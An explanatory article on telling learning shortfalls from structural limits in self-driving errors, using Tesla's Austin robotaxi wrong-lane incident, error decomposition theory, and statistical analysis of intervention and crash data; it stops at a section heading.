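# Telling a learning shortfall from a structural limit in the errors of early self-driving systems

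## What makes a driving error a learning shortfall or a structural limit?

Self-driving software steers, brakes and accelerates a car on public roads with little or no help from a person. Companies release it in stages, and early versions make mistakes that startle other drivers, such as running a red light, braking hard for no visible reason or picking the wrong lane. Some observers think the software has learned from too little driving and will improve as its maker adds recordings. Others think its cameras, its onboard computer or the way it learns will keep it from doing the job, however much driving it learns from. Most of the public argument concerns two American companies, Tesla and Waymo. Tesla relies on cameras and sells its software to car owners as Full Self-Driving, or FSD. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, runs robotaxis that carry both cameras and lidar,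 a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

One widely watched error happened on June 22, 2025, the day Tesla began offering robotaxi rides in Austin, Texas. A Model Y carrying the investor Rob Maurer pulled into a left-turn lane with its turn signal on, but then the steering wheel wobbled and the car went straight ahead into a lane meant for oncoming traffic, according to Reuters' *Tesla's robotaxi peppered with driving mistakes in Texas tests* (2025). No car was coming the other way. Timothy B. Lee's *What I learned watching 78 videos from Tesla's Austin robotaxis*, in Understanding AI, reports that the blue ribbon marking the intended path on the car's screen jumped back and forth between turning left and continuing straight, and that the car ended up in the opposing left-turn lane. It crossed a double yellow line to get back to its own side, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla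 Robotaxi Videos Show Speeding, Driving into Wrong Lane* (2025). Reuters put the time in the wrong lane at about 6 seconds, while CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis face scrutiny after erratic driving caught on camera* (2025) put it at 10.

Dan Ives, a financial analyst who favours Tesla, said that week that the company would fix any issues it ran into. The automation researcher Missy Cummings had already argued the opposite in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*. She wrote that these systems guess from statistics and lack judgement when the world does not match their training data. Because of how such a car works, the Austin video cannot show which of them is right.

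### How a learned driving system works

Sensors send a stream of measurements to a computer in the car. The computer runs a neural network, a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Engineers set those numbers by training the network, usually starting with recordings of people driving.

Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, built a simple network of this type at the chip maker NVIDIA. Three cameras facing forward, left and right each supply ten small images a second. The network compresses every image into a list of numbers and combines these with the car's speed, its acceleration and a navigation command. It then outputs 15 points that the car should pass through over the next 3 seconds. During training, a program repeatedly compares those points with the path the human driver took and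 adjusts the network's parameters to shrink the gap, using up to 8,192 hours of recorded driving. Engineers call this imitation learning, or behaviour cloning, because the system learns to copy human driving.

The navigation command matters for the Austin case. A picture of a junction fits both a left turn and a straight crossing, so a network that outputs a single path must be told which one the route requires. Naumann and colleagues therefore fed in the type of manoeuvre, the distance to it and the angle of the turn. If that command flips at the last moment, the car will waver even if the network is faultless.

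Tesla's network takes in far more input, according to an October 2025 post by Ashok Elluswamy, who leads AI at the company, translated in Wallstreetcn's *Tesla's AI Head Reveals for the First Time the Methodology Behind FSD* (2025). It receives half a minute of video from seven cameras at 36 frames a second, plus speed, sound, maps and the planned route. He estimates that this amounts to about 2 billion pieces of input, which the network has to reduce to the next steering command and the next acceleration command. He considers it extremely hard for the network to learn the right causes without also picking up chance associations. Researchers call that failure causal confusion, meaning that the network acts on a cue that accompanies the right action in the recordings but does not cause it. For example, a car might go straight because the vehicle ahead did, regardless of the arrow on the road.

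Tesla's system is end-to-end, meaning that one trained network, or a jointly trained set of networks, turns sensor input into a driving path. "The gradients flow all the way from controls to sensor inputs," Elluswamy wrote, as quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*. Gradients are the corrections that training passes back through a network. The older, modular approach splits the work. A perception module finds lanes, signals and other road users, a prediction module forecasts how they will move, and a planning module chooses the path. Engineers build and tune each module separately. Naumann and colleagues note that the modules lose information as they pass it along and that their errors compound.

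End-to-end systems can make errors harder to diagnose. An engineer can check whether a modular car's perception system detected the turn arrow, but an end-to-end car may have no such intermediate result to check. Elluswamy concedes that debugging can be difficult, but says this causes little trouble in practice because Tesla also trains its network to produce readable outputs, such as a three-dimensional reconstruction of the surroundings.

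### Tests and stages of release

In an open-loop test, engineers replay a recording and measure how far the system's proposed path at each moment is from the path the human took. In a closed-loop test, the system controls the car, in simulation or on the road, so its actions change what it sees next. The trouble in Austin built up over several seconds as the car wavered, lost its chance to turn, and left the junction in a bad position. That sequence can't develop in an open-loop test, which returns the car to the human's path at every step.

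Open-loop and closed-loop tests can disagree badly. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) used nuPlan, a large public driving dataset, and found that forecasting a human's path and planning a good one are "fundamentally misaligned" tasks. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* found that, on a popular dataset of mostly simple scenes, networks given the car's own speed as an input planned mainly from the car's motion and made little use of the cameras. Elluswamy likewise warns that good open-loop results may not carry over to the road. Closed-loop simulation has weaknesses too. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) points out that artists build most simulators by hand, which limits realism, and that simulators take a lot of computation to run.

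"Beta" software is released to users before its maker considers it finished. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, treats "FSD (Beta)" and "FSD (Supervised)" as trade names for a single Tesla system, so the change of label alone is not evidence of a change in design. Whether a person has to watch the road matters much more. In supervised operation, a human remains responsible and must be ready to take over at any moment. Engineers count an intervention when that person takes over or stops the car. In driverless operation, nobody has that duty, and liability passes to the company, as techAU's *Tesla's Full Self Driving (FSD) finally lives up to its name* (2025) explains.

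The Austin rides of June 2025 fell somewhere in between. Nobody sat behind the wheel, but a Tesla employee rode in the front passenger seat as a monitor, and one video that Reuters described shows a monitor pressing a button to stop the car. Tesla has since removed these monitors from most of its service outside the San Francisco Bay Area, according to Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026). The software must now meet a higher standard in those cars, because a fairly high error rate can be tolerable when a supervisor catches nearly every wrong-lane choice but would be dangerous without one.

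### The two diagnoses

Both diagnoses are counterfactual claims about how often an error would occur if the training data grew and the rest of the design stayed the same.

Let r(n, D) be the rate of a given error after a system with design D is trained on an amount n of data. The rate could be, for instance, wrong-lane entries per 10,000 junctions with a turn-only lane. Let r* be the highest acceptable rate, and let N be the most data the company could feasibly gather and use.

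- An error is a learning shortfall if r(n, D) falls to r* or below for some n no greater than N.
- An error is a structural limit if r(n, D) stays above r* for every n up to N.
- An ordinary fault has a local cause, such as a wrong rule, map entry, setting or remote operator's action, and belongs to neither diagnosis.

The amount n reflects the relevance of the data as well as the hours recorded. Driving has a long tail of situations that are each very rare but together common, and a thousand hours of motorway driving may add nothing about turn lanes. In the recordings that Naumann and colleagues used, cars were keeping their lane 91.8% of the time and turning only 5.2% of the time. A company that searches its fleet's data for turn-lane conflicts may fix in weeks an error that would persist for years under ordinary collection, and that fix would still count as learning from data.

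Most of the disagreement is about D, the design held fixed, which covers sensors, onboard computer, network size and training method. Tesla has changed nearly all of these within about two years. For version 13 of FSD, which customers were using in June 2025, Tesla's release notes listed 4.2 times more data, 5 times more training computation and new network designs, according to Tessie's *Version 2025.14.9* (2025). Teslarati reported that Elon Musk said version 14 had ten times the parameters. In June 2026 Tesla announced an upgrade to the reinforcement-learning stage of training, in which a system tries out actions and the results are scored, according to Tessie's *Version 2026.14.6.11* (2026). Tesla says version 15 will have roughly ten times more parameters than earlier builds, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Robotaxi will be a 24/7 service* (2026).

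A claim that "FSD cannot do this" may therefore be true of one network and false of the next, on the same cameras. The onboard computer imposes a different kind of limit, because a larger network takes longer to respond and a car has to respond at once. As Dragomir Anguelov, who heads an AI research team at Waymo, told Lee, "we are not driving a data center on wheels." Tesla Oracle's *Tesla (TSLA) begins the rollout of FSD v14 software update 2025.32.8.5* reported that Tesla restricted version 14 to its newer AI4 computer because the older one, HW3, lacked the processing power. Tesla has also told owners of HW3 cars that their hardware cannot support unsupervised driving, according to UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US* (2026). By Tesla's own account, then, cars that keep HW3 have a structural limit that rules out driverless operation, but this limit comes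 from the computer and doesn't show whether cameras impose one too.

Two people can give opposite diagnoses of the same error and both be right if one treats the network as fixed and the other treats only the sensors as fixed.

### The parts of an error

Statistical learning theory offers a way to break an error down by origin. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, gave a standard version in 2008. They start from a loss, a number that measures how far an output lies from the right one, and from the average loss E(f) that a rule f would incur over all the situations it might meet. Four rules then matter:

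- f* is the best rule of any kind, given the input.
- f*_F is the best rule within the family F that the chosen network can represent.
- f_n is the rule in that family that fits the n training examples best.
- f̃_n is the rule that training actually delivers, since training stops before it reaches the perfect fit.

The average loss of the finished system is the loss of the best rule plus the three gaps between one rule and the next:

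E(f̃_n) = E(f*) + [E(f*_F) − E(f*)] + [E(f_n) − E(f*_F)] + [E(f̃_n) − E(f_n)]

The bracketed gaps, averaged over the possible training sets, are the approximation error, the estimation error and the optimisation error. Bottou and Bousquet use E(f*) as a benchmark and analyse only the excess above it. For a car, E(f*) should be a separate term, because it is the error that is unavoidable given the sensor input.

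Unavoidable error arises when the same input can call for different actions. If two scenes look identical to the cameras but only one has a clear lane beyond the junction, no software can be right in both. A new sensor can reduce this error by changing the input, but more recordings from the same sensors cannot. However, it is easy to blame the sensors too soon. According to Cummings, when a Cruise robotaxi hit the back of a bus in March 2023, its lidar had detected the bus correctly but the software had rejected the reading. The car therefore already had the input it needed to avoid the error.

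Approximation error measures what the network cannot represent even with ideal parameters. A larger or better-designed network lowers it, but more data does not. Estimation error comes from training on a finite sample, so more data reduces it. Bottou and Bousquet cite rates between 1/√n and 1/n, where n is the number of training examples, so four times the data cuts estimation error to between a half and a quarter. Larger networks tend to raise it. In the simplest bound, it grows with √(d/n), where d is the number of parameters, so a network ten times larger would need ten times the data to keep the bound the same. They call that bound pessimistic in many important cases.

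Optimisation error is the part of a model's error that remains because training stopped early. More data does not reliably reduce it, and makes each pass over the data take longer. When computing time is fixed, a company may get the best result by training on only part of its data.

As an invented example, suppose a car takes the wrong lane at 10 of every 10,000 junctions with a turn-only lane. Of these errors, 0.5 are unavoidable, 1.5 come from approximation, 8 come from estimation and none come from imperfect training. If the estimation part shrinks as 1/√n, four times the data brings the total to 6 and sixteen times brings it to 4. A company that can accept 5, because a supervisor catches most of them, has a learning shortfall that about seven times the data would fix. A company that needs a rate of 1, because the car is empty, has a structural limit, since more data can never bring the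 total below 2. If a larger network removes the approximation error, the company can reach a rate of 1 only with 256 times the original data, even if the larger network needs no more data than the small one to keep estimation error equally low. Whether the company can reach its target then depends on whether it can feasibly get that much data.

Researchers who measure such curves on real systems call the fitted formula a scaling law. It describes how error falls as training data, network size or computation grows. The error floor is the error that the formula predicts would remain with unlimited data. In the invented example, the floor is 2 with the small network and 0.5 with the large one.

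Bottou and Bousquet assume that the training examples are drawn independently from the same distribution that the system will later face. Driving breaks this assumption because a car in closed loop partly creates its own distribution. A small mistake can carry it into a position that careful human drivers seldom reach and the recordings seldom contain. The decomposition therefore describes open-loop error better than it describes behaviour on the road.

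### Two sources outside the decomposition

The theory takes the loss as given, so the "best" rule f* is best only by that measure and can drive badly if the loss does not match good driving. Suppose the loss is the squared distance from a human's path, and in some scene half the drivers turn left and half go straight. The path with the lowest average loss then runs midway between the two, where no driver would go. More recordings of the same scene would only make the estimate of that midway path more precise.

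Human habits raise the same problem. On the first day in Austin, another robotaxi drove at 39 miles per hour where the limit was 35, and its passenger approved because the car was keeping up with traffic, Claims Journal reported. A network that copies people will copy their speeding too. Elluswamy considers copying human judgement a strength, and gives the example of a car that briefly uses an empty oncoming lane to avoid a huge puddle, a choice that is hard to write down as a rule. Anguelov is less enthusiastic and told Lee that imitation learning "has a lot of limitations". Switching to reinforcement learning may fix this kind of mismatch, but it changes the training method, so anyone who holds the method fixed has to call the original error a structural limit.

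Ordinary faults also fall outside the theory, since they may not involve the learned network. NHTSA found that several FSD cars had made errors at red lights at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, and Tesla sent out an update for that intersection, according to the electric-car news site Electrek. Such a narrow repair suggests, but does not prove, a cause specific to that intersection. Maps may also cause errors. A reviewer at Teslarati complained that Tesla combines navigation data from Google Maps, TomTom, OpenStreetMap and other sources, which can give conflicting lane layouts.

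### Six explanations of the Austin error

Each source of error suggests a possible cause for what happened in Austin. None of these causes is established.

| Source of error | A possible cause in Austin | Effect of more data, design unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Unavoidable, given the sensor input | The cameras did not show, in time, which lanes beyond the junction served which direction | None |
| Approximation | The network was too small to keep track of the route and the lane layout together | None |
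| Estimation | The training data held too few junctions where the lane and the route disagree | Shrinks the error |
| Optimisation | Tesla stopped training before the network had settled on a stable response | Uncertain; may worsen it if training time is fixed |
| Training goal | Training scored each moment's path separately and did not penalise a change of plan | Little or none; more of the same recordings reinforce the goal |
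| Ordinary fault | The route instruction flipped, or a remote operator stepped in | None |

The video fits all six causes because it shows only outputs: the turn signal, the ribbon on the screen, the steering wheel and the car's position. Any of them could leave the car alternating between two plans until it was too late to carry out either one properly.

Euronews (2025) reported that a big yellow arrow marked the lane as left-turn only, which makes a simple failure to see the marking slightly less likely, though the cameras may have had a poor view of the lanes on the far side. According to Lee, the car hesitated over another left turn later in the same ride, then went straight and took the next one. This makes a single bad map entry slightly less likely, but an unreliable route planner could still be the cause, since it could send conflicting instructions anywhere.

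Remote control is harder to judge as an explanation. The day after the launch, Fortune (2025) could not establish what influence the monitors had or whether staff sometimes drove the cars remotely. Engadget's *Tesla's first robotaxi rides are already running into a few bumps* (2025) also left open whether the car had corrected itself. Customers' cars provide a partial check, since their owners sit at the wheel and no remote operator drives. A tester whom Fortune (2025) interviewed that July saw similar failings in the customer version, including driving in the wrong lane. When NHTSA opened an investigation of FSD in October 2025, it counted 4 crash reports from the manufacturer, 6 complaints and 1 media report of cars that went straight from a turn-only lane or turned from a through lane. Errors of this type evidently happen without a remote driver and at more than one junction. The error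 in Maurer's ride could still have had a local cause, and the counts do not help to choose among the other five explanations.

Even a later improvement would be hard to interpret. Tesla moved navigation and routing into the neural network with version 14 in October 2025, according to release notes published by Electrek (2025). If wrong-lane errors became rarer afterwards, a conflict between the route planner and the network would be a natural explanation for the Austin wobble. But the same release brought the tenfold increase in parameters, so the improvement could also mean that the earlier network was too small. The route instruction, camera images and any remote commands from the few seconds of the wobble would narrow the possible explanations considerably. Tesla did not respond when Reuters asked for comment.

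## What can videos, interventions and crash counts show?

People outside Tesla do not have the logs from Maurer's ride, so they have to judge the software from passengers' videos, drivers' records of when they took over, and the crash reports that Tesla must file with NHTSA. At best, each of these gives an error rate, and its accuracy depends on how the cases were chosen and how the miles were counted.

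### Videos from Austin

In the two weeks after the launch, Lee watched 78 videos for Understanding AI, covering more than 16 hours of driving and nearly 100 rides. He found eight mistakes:

- One car, Maurer's, ended up in the wrong lane.
- Three cars slowed or braked suddenly, one for no obvious reason, one near a police car that stood in an adjacent parking lot, and one while driving toward the sun.
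- Two cars chose bad places to let passengers out, the middle of an intersection and a left-turn lane.
- One car was behind a UPS vehicle that began to reverse, and the monitor stopped it.
- One car touched a parked car with its tyre while squeezing past.

Lee called all eight fairly minor and thought the launch had gone as well as anyone could have expected. But he warned that the footage was not a random sample, because pro-Tesla influencers with early access had filmed it. He also had not watched 16 hours of human or Waymo driving for comparison. And he could not tell how much of the driving the software had done, because a Tesla employee's photograph from launch day appeared to show a desk with a steering wheel, which could have been used to drive the cars remotely.

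Watching whole rides was still a better method than collecting viral clips, because it shows how much uneventful driving surrounds each mistake. But the rides contained too few mistakes to estimate error rates precisely. If mistakes occur independently at a steady average rate, their count follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for rare events. Eight mistakes in 16 hours are then consistent with any true rate from about one an hour to one every 4.6 hours, at 95% confidence. The wrong-lane error happened only once, so its range runs from one every 3 hours to one every 630 hours, which is too wide to show much about how common the error was.

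The videos provide a little more evidence about causes. Lee saw a Waymo brake hard and jerk its wheel under an overpass, although he had watched far less Waymo footage. Waymo's cars have lidar, so a camera-only design cannot explain all sudden braking, though it may explain what happened with the car that faced the sun.

Tesla's staff have seen much more footage. TechSpot, summarising a Reuters investigation, describes a data-labelling office in Utah where hundreds of workers tag clips from cars running FSD. Former employees said the clips often showed the system missing hazards or failing to respond to emergency vehicles, and drivers taking over at the last second. Some showed cars hitting animals or failing to slow in time for pedestrians. According to a reader's comment under *Tesla's Not-A-Robotaxi Service* (2026) on DSHR's Blog, Reuters interviewed nine former labellers and a former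 self-driving engineer, and seven of the labellers said they would not ride in a car under FSD's control. These accounts are good evidence that the errors happen but poor evidence of how often, because a company looking for training material has good reason to pick out failures.

### Miles between interventions

Interventions are far more common than crashes, so they give usable numbers much sooner. Tesla owners log theirs on a community website, which counts an intervention as critical if the driver thought it was necessary to prevent something serious. According to Fortune, the site's data in July 2025 showed one critical intervention about every 340 miles for software version 13.2.9, across city and highway driving. For version 14, the comment on DSHR's Blog quotes one every 1,996 miles overall and one every 869 miles in cities, based on more than 344,000 logged miles.

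That looks like a nearly sixfold improvement, too large to be due to chance. The version 14 drivers logged about 172 critical interventions, or one per 1,996 miles, which is enough data to place their average between roughly 1,700 and 2,300 miles. Bias is a bigger worry, because contributors volunteer and they compete for weekly recognition, as Fortune noted. Nervous drivers also take over earlier than relaxed ones, and drivers who come to trust a new version may let it continue in situations where they would once have braked.

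The mix of roads also affects the average distance between interventions. Suppose version 14 needs a critical intervention every 869 miles in cities and every 10,000 miles on highways (the highway figure is hypothetical). If city driving rises from 36% to 42% of the total, the overall average falls by 12%, from about 2,090 miles to 1,850, with no change in the software.

An intervention also differs from a crash. The comment on DSHR's Blog quotes the writer Will Lockett, who compared one critical intervention per 1,996 miles with one crash per 375,000 miles for American drivers and concluded that FSD crashes 187 times as often as people do. That would follow only if every critical intervention had prevented a crash that was otherwise certain to happen. Nobody knows what proportion did, because the driver takes over before anyone can see what the car would have done next.

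Tesla has fuller records, but they may not show a smooth trend. Former employees said that internal measures such as the frequency of interventions could rise or fall with each update. "It would go up and down like the stock market," one of them said, according to TechSpot.

### Counting crashes

A crash is harder to dispute than an intervention, and companies have a legal duty to report it. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* sets different standards for automated driving systems, which include Tesla's Texas robotaxis under the company's own filings, and driver assistance, which includes FSD in customers' cars. For an automated driving system, the company must report a crash if the system was in use within 30 seconds of it and the crash caused an injury or a certain amount of property damage. For driver assistance, the company must report a crash only if it killed someone,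 sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag or struck a vulnerable road user such as a cyclist. A scraped bumper can therefore be reportable for a robotaxi but not for a customer's car running similar software.

Tesla's robotaxi crash count has grown quickly. It was 14 up to January 2026, according to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*. Electrek counted 22 reports in July 2026 and 36 after NHTSA's September release, according to UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*. By November the total was 43. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, from Brad Munchen's Substack newsletter Motorhead (2026), bases that figure on NHTSA's files, with 19 crashes in cars with a monitor on board and 24 in cars without one. Electrek also found 43, according to UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in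 the US in two months*.

The median speed in the 43 crash reports was 1 mile per hour and the highest was 29. Four of the crashes involved the Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built two-seat robotaxi. One Cybercab drove into a large water-filled pothole, one went over a kerb at up to 3 miles per hour, and other drivers hit the remaining two. Four more Cybercabs crashed while test drivers were supervising them, one at 53 miles per hour. Tesla filed those crashes under driver assistance. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, adds the two groups to reach a total of eight.

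Even a simple crash count can depend on whether a crash is reported under automated driving or driver assistance. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA safety records*, a copy of the individual reports, lists four Tesla crashes in Austin in September 2025, three under automated driving and one, at 0 miles per hour, under driver assistance. Electrek's list of robotaxi crashes also has four for that month, including a collision between a cyclist and a stationary car. If that collision is the one reported at 0 miles per hour, the early total is 14 with the driver-assistance report and 13 without it.

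### Fourteen crashes and an uncertain mileage

A crash rate can't be calculated without the distance driven, which NHTSA does not require companies to report. Electrek's *Tesla ‘Robotaxi’ adds 5 more crashes in Austin in a month* (2026) estimated that the fleet had covered about 800,000 miles by mid-January 2026. Its 14 crashes over that distance give a rate of one per 57,000 miles, but with so few crashes, the 95% Poisson interval runs from about one per 34,000 miles to one per 105,000.

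According to Tesla's safety report, American drivers have one minor collision every 229,000 miles. At that rate, the fleet would have had 3 or 4 crashes rather than the 14 reported, and the chance of 14 or more would be about 2 in 100,000. Bad luck is therefore very unlikely to explain the gap, but a difference in definitions might. In 4 of the 14 reports the Tesla was stationary, and nobody knows how many of the other contacts would have been counted in the figures for human drivers.

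It is much harder to tell whether the rate was getting better or worse. Electrek wrote that it "keeps getting worse", but its two headline rates, one crash per 55,000 miles and then one per 57,000, show a tiny improvement. Nine of the 14 crashes happened by the end of November and five in the following six weeks or so, so the trend depends on how many miles the fleet drove in each period. Electrek's two articles give different mileages. *Tesla’s own Robotaxi data confirms crash rate 3x worse than humans* gives about 500,000 miles by November, based on a chart in Tesla's report for the fourth quarter of 2025, while the February article gives roughly 700,000, based on the same quarter's mileage data.

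Neither reading fits well with what Tesla told investors in October 2025. *Tesla's Robotaxis are already crashing in Austin* (Jacobs) reports that the Austin fleet had covered about 250,000 miles by then. To reach 500,000 by the end of November, it would have had to drive as far in five or six weeks as in its first four months. The chart may well include the San Francisco Bay Area, where Tesla's service runs with a driver at the wheel. *Tesla Robotaxi passes 2.4 million paid miles* (Juurikas, 2026) lists the Bay Area among the service's live markets when reporting a later total from Tesla. If the Austin fleet had kept up its early pace, it would have covered about 330,000 miles by the end of November and 425,000 by mid-January.

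The table compares the three possibilities. If the crash rate never changed, each of the 14 crashes had a chance of falling in the later period equal to that period's share of the miles. The last column gives the resulting probability that five or more would fall in that period.

| Miles by end of November | Miles by mid-January | Miles per crash, first nine | Miles per crash, last five | Chance of five or more late crashes at a constant rate |
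|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 800,000 | 56,000 | 60,000 | 65% |
| 700,000 | 800,000 | 78,000 | 20,000 | 2% |
| 330,000 | 425,000 | 37,000 | 19,000 | 19% |

The same crashes can thus show a flat record or a sharp decline, depending only on how someone read a chart. The October figure of 425,000 miles also raises the overall crash rate to one per 30,000 miles, almost twice Electrek's rate.

An improvement would be just as hard to confirm. Suppose the fleet had 14 crashes over some distance and then seven over the same distance again. If the true crash rate had not changed, a split of those 21 crashes at least that favourable would still occur by chance about 9% of the time. The second count would have to fall to five before that chance dropped below 5%. If a company did halve its crash rate, an outsider would need several times as many crashes, or a much better way of measuring, to be confident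 of the improvement.

### What else moves the rate

Until January 22, 2026, every Austin robotaxi carried a monitor who could stop it, so the early crash rate measures the software and the monitor together. The software alone might have crashed far more often. If the robotaxis needed a critical intervention as often as customers' cars did in mid-2025, once every 340 miles, monitors stepped in about 170 times for each reported crash. Slightly more alert monitors could then noticeably lower the crash rate without any change in the software. Crashes could also rise when Tesla removes the monitors, even if the software has not become worse.

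Remote operators, by contrast, have added some crashes to the count. In July 2025 a car in Austin would not move on, and the operator who took over drove it over a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 miles per hour. In January 2026 another operator drove a car into a construction barrier at 9 miles per hour. UA.News lists three more collisions, with a tree stump in Houston, a parked SUV in Dallas and a dumpster in Austin. According to Motorhead, Tesla still reported its system as engaged in all five cases, and in four of them the car had stopped or could not proceed before the operator took control. In those four, the operator caused the collision, which makes it an ordinary fault, but the software had already failed less visibly by getting stuck. Tesla does not disclose how often its operators take over, so outsiders cannot calculate the risk per takeover.

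For most of the first year, outsiders could not have sorted Tesla's crashes this way, because Tesla had asked NHTSA to withhold the written description of every one as confidential, while Waymo and Zoox published theirs. By May 2026 descriptions had become public, and Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* relays what TechCrunch found in them: two of the remote-operator crashes, two cars that clipped other vehicles' mirrors, and one that could not avoid a dog. Tesla has withheld the descriptions of the four supervised Cybercab crashes. NHTSA's rules also let a company claim confidentiality for the version of the driving system, the detail an outsider would most need to see whether a new release had fixed anything.

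Crash rates are also hard to compare between companies. Jacobs compared one Tesla crash per 62,500 miles with one Waymo crash per 98,600. The Tesla figure divides 250,000 miles by the four crashes since September and leaves out three from July. Including those gives one per 36,000. The Waymo figure uses 1,267 crashes over about 125 million miles, many of them from before June 2025, when NHTSA introduced a minimum level of property damage for reporting minor crashes. Waymo therefore had to report small scrapes that Tesla, whose robotaxis started a few days after the change, might not have had to. Correcting for either difference makes Tesla look worse by comparison. So does accounting for Tesla's monitors, who could prevent crashes, since Waymo's cars had nobody on board to do so.

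### Did Tesla's record get worse in 2026?

Motorhead argued in November 2026 that crashes had risen faster than miles, both for robotaxis and for customers' cars. The robotaxi argument starts from crash counts for driverless cars, which had three crashes a month from May to July, then nine in August and six in September.

But the driverless fleet was also growing fast. In late July Tesla reported a total of 380,000 miles without a monitor, according to Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*. Electrek reported around 1 million about six weeks later, and Motorhead reports nearly 2 million through September. If the fleet had driven 380,000 miles by the end of July, it had one crash per 42,000 miles over the first nine crashes and about one per 108,000 over the next 15. The rate more than halved, and a drop that large would happen only about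 3% of the time if the underlying rate were constant. If the fleet had already reached 500,000 miles by the end of July, the chance is 12%.

On the published mileage, robotaxis crashed less often per mile, the opposite of what Motorhead claimed. But that mileage may be unreliable. The 380,000 miles were part of a total for paying customers, according to The Standard's *Teslas once bullish tone on robotaxis shifts*. One Electrek reader suspected that the later figure also includes test driving by empty Cybercabs, much of it from before July. If the driverless cars had actually covered 750,000 of the 2 million miles by the end of July, the trend would be flat. If they had covered more, Motorhead would be right. Tesla could settle this by publishing monthly miles under a single definition.

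Tesla's own summary is no more reliable. According to Fox Business, Elluswamy said that any reported incidents in those 380,000 miles involved "other actors impacting us when we were stationary". The Houston car that hit a tree stump in May does not fit that description, even if a remote operator was driving it.

For customers' cars, Motorhead counted the January to September crashes in which airbags went off. These rose 186% from the year before, to 414, on city streets and other non-highway roads, and 160%, to 536, on highways. The total rose about 171%, so crashes per mile increased only if the distance driven grew by less than that. Motorhead adds that the city share of FSD miles rose from 36% to 42% between two of Tesla's safety reports, and that city driving is more complex.

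The shift explains very little here. On these figures, airbag crashes per mile in the earlier year were about 25% more frequent in cities than on highways, so moving six points of the mileage to city streets would raise the overall rate by only about 1%. Surprisingly, crashes per highway mile seem to have grown faster than crashes per city mile, but this may come from a mismatch in the data. NHTSA's file covers all of Tesla's driver assistance, including Autopilot, an older and simpler system, while Tesla's mileage shares cover FSD alone. Public records often do not separate the two. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) could identify the system in use in three deaths only as one or the other.

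Tesla's comparison of FSD with human drivers is also flawed. The company reports one major crash per 5.3 million FSD miles and one per 660,000 miles of typical American driving, according to Particle.news' *Tesla FSD Passes 10 Billion Miles With Consumer Autonomy Still Distant*. Tesla counts its own crashes only when an airbag goes off, but the federal data it uses for everyone else include milder ones, as TechSpot explains. It also counts a crash only if FSD was active in the five seconds before it, while NHTSA uses 30 seconds. Drivers choose when to switch FSD on and tend to switch it off when the road gets difficult. The gap narrows considerably when the crashes are comparable, but it still does not isolate the software's contribution.

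### How many miles would prove safety?

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, of the American research institute RAND, worked out how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety, in a report called *Driving to Safety*. The simplest case supposes that the cars have no failures at all. If the true rate is r per mile, the chance of driving m miles without one is e^(−rm). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below r, that chance must be no more than 5%, which requires

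m = −ln(0.05) / r ≈ 3 / r

American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so self-driving cars would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that their rate is no higher. Waymo had driven more than 220 million autonomous miles by the end of March 2026, according to The Standard, which is less than this minimum. Tesla's driverless fleet had driven nearly 2 million miles, less than 1% of the minimum.

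The same formula requires far fewer miles for more common events. To show that a robotaxi has minor collisions no more than once per 229,000 miles, Tesla would need about 690,000 miles without one. A single collision raises the required distance to about 1.1 million miles. American drivers have one major collision per 699,000 miles, according to Tesla's report, and showing that a robotaxi does no worse would take 2.1 million miles without one.

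It takes far fewer miles to show that a system is much worse than a human driver than to show that it is safe, because a bad system soon accumulates crashes. Public arguments tend to miss this asymmetry. A few months without a serious crash are very weak evidence of safety, and Lee was right to draw no conclusion about safety from a fleet with fewer than 10,000 miles. The formula also assumes that the software stays the same throughout. Tesla changes its software every few months, so someone must either justify counting the early miles as evidence about the new version or restart the count.

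### From a rate to a cause

Suppose Tesla published all the data missing from the calculations above, and its robotaxis turned out to crash once per 50,000 miles, give or take 5%. A regulator could act on that figure, but it would not show whether the crashes came from a learning shortfall or a structural limit. A crash rate averages many different errors and gives only a single point on the curve of error against training data.

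A second data point would be of limited help. Tesla redesigned the network for version 14, so the jump from 340 to 1,996 miles per critical intervention may not have come from extra data. Preparing for one place can also improve the figures. Before the Austin launch, workers spent weeks collecting video of specific routes and labelling lane markings, kerbs and traffic signals by hand, according to TechSpot. Better driving on those streets would count as learning from more relevant data, but it would give little reason to expect better driving in Houston.

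A flat rate is equally ambiguous. The design could have reached its limit, but the software could also have improved while Tesla sent it into new cities or removed the monitors, or one kind of error could have replaced another. The wrong-lane error could disappear without noticeably changing a total of 43 crashes, most of them at walking pace.

Descriptions of individual crashes provide more evidence about the cause than totals do, but they don't identify it. The Cybercab that drove into the flooded pothole may have had too few such potholes in its training data, or its cameras may have been unable to show how deep the water was. Ten more similar crashes would establish that Cybercabs handle flooded potholes badly. To find out why, someone would have to train the same network on more examples of flooded potholes and see whether the error went away.

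## Do driving errors keep falling as training data grows?

Only Tesla can retrain its network, but other researchers have run this kind of experiment on their own systems. They train copies of one design on larger and larger sets of recorded driving, test every copy on the same scenes and plot the error against the amount of data. In open-loop tests, the error kept falling in all the large studies, though each further gain required more data than the last. In closed-loop tests, some researchers found that improvement slowed or stopped early, while Waymo's researchers found that it continued.

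### From 16 hours to 8,192

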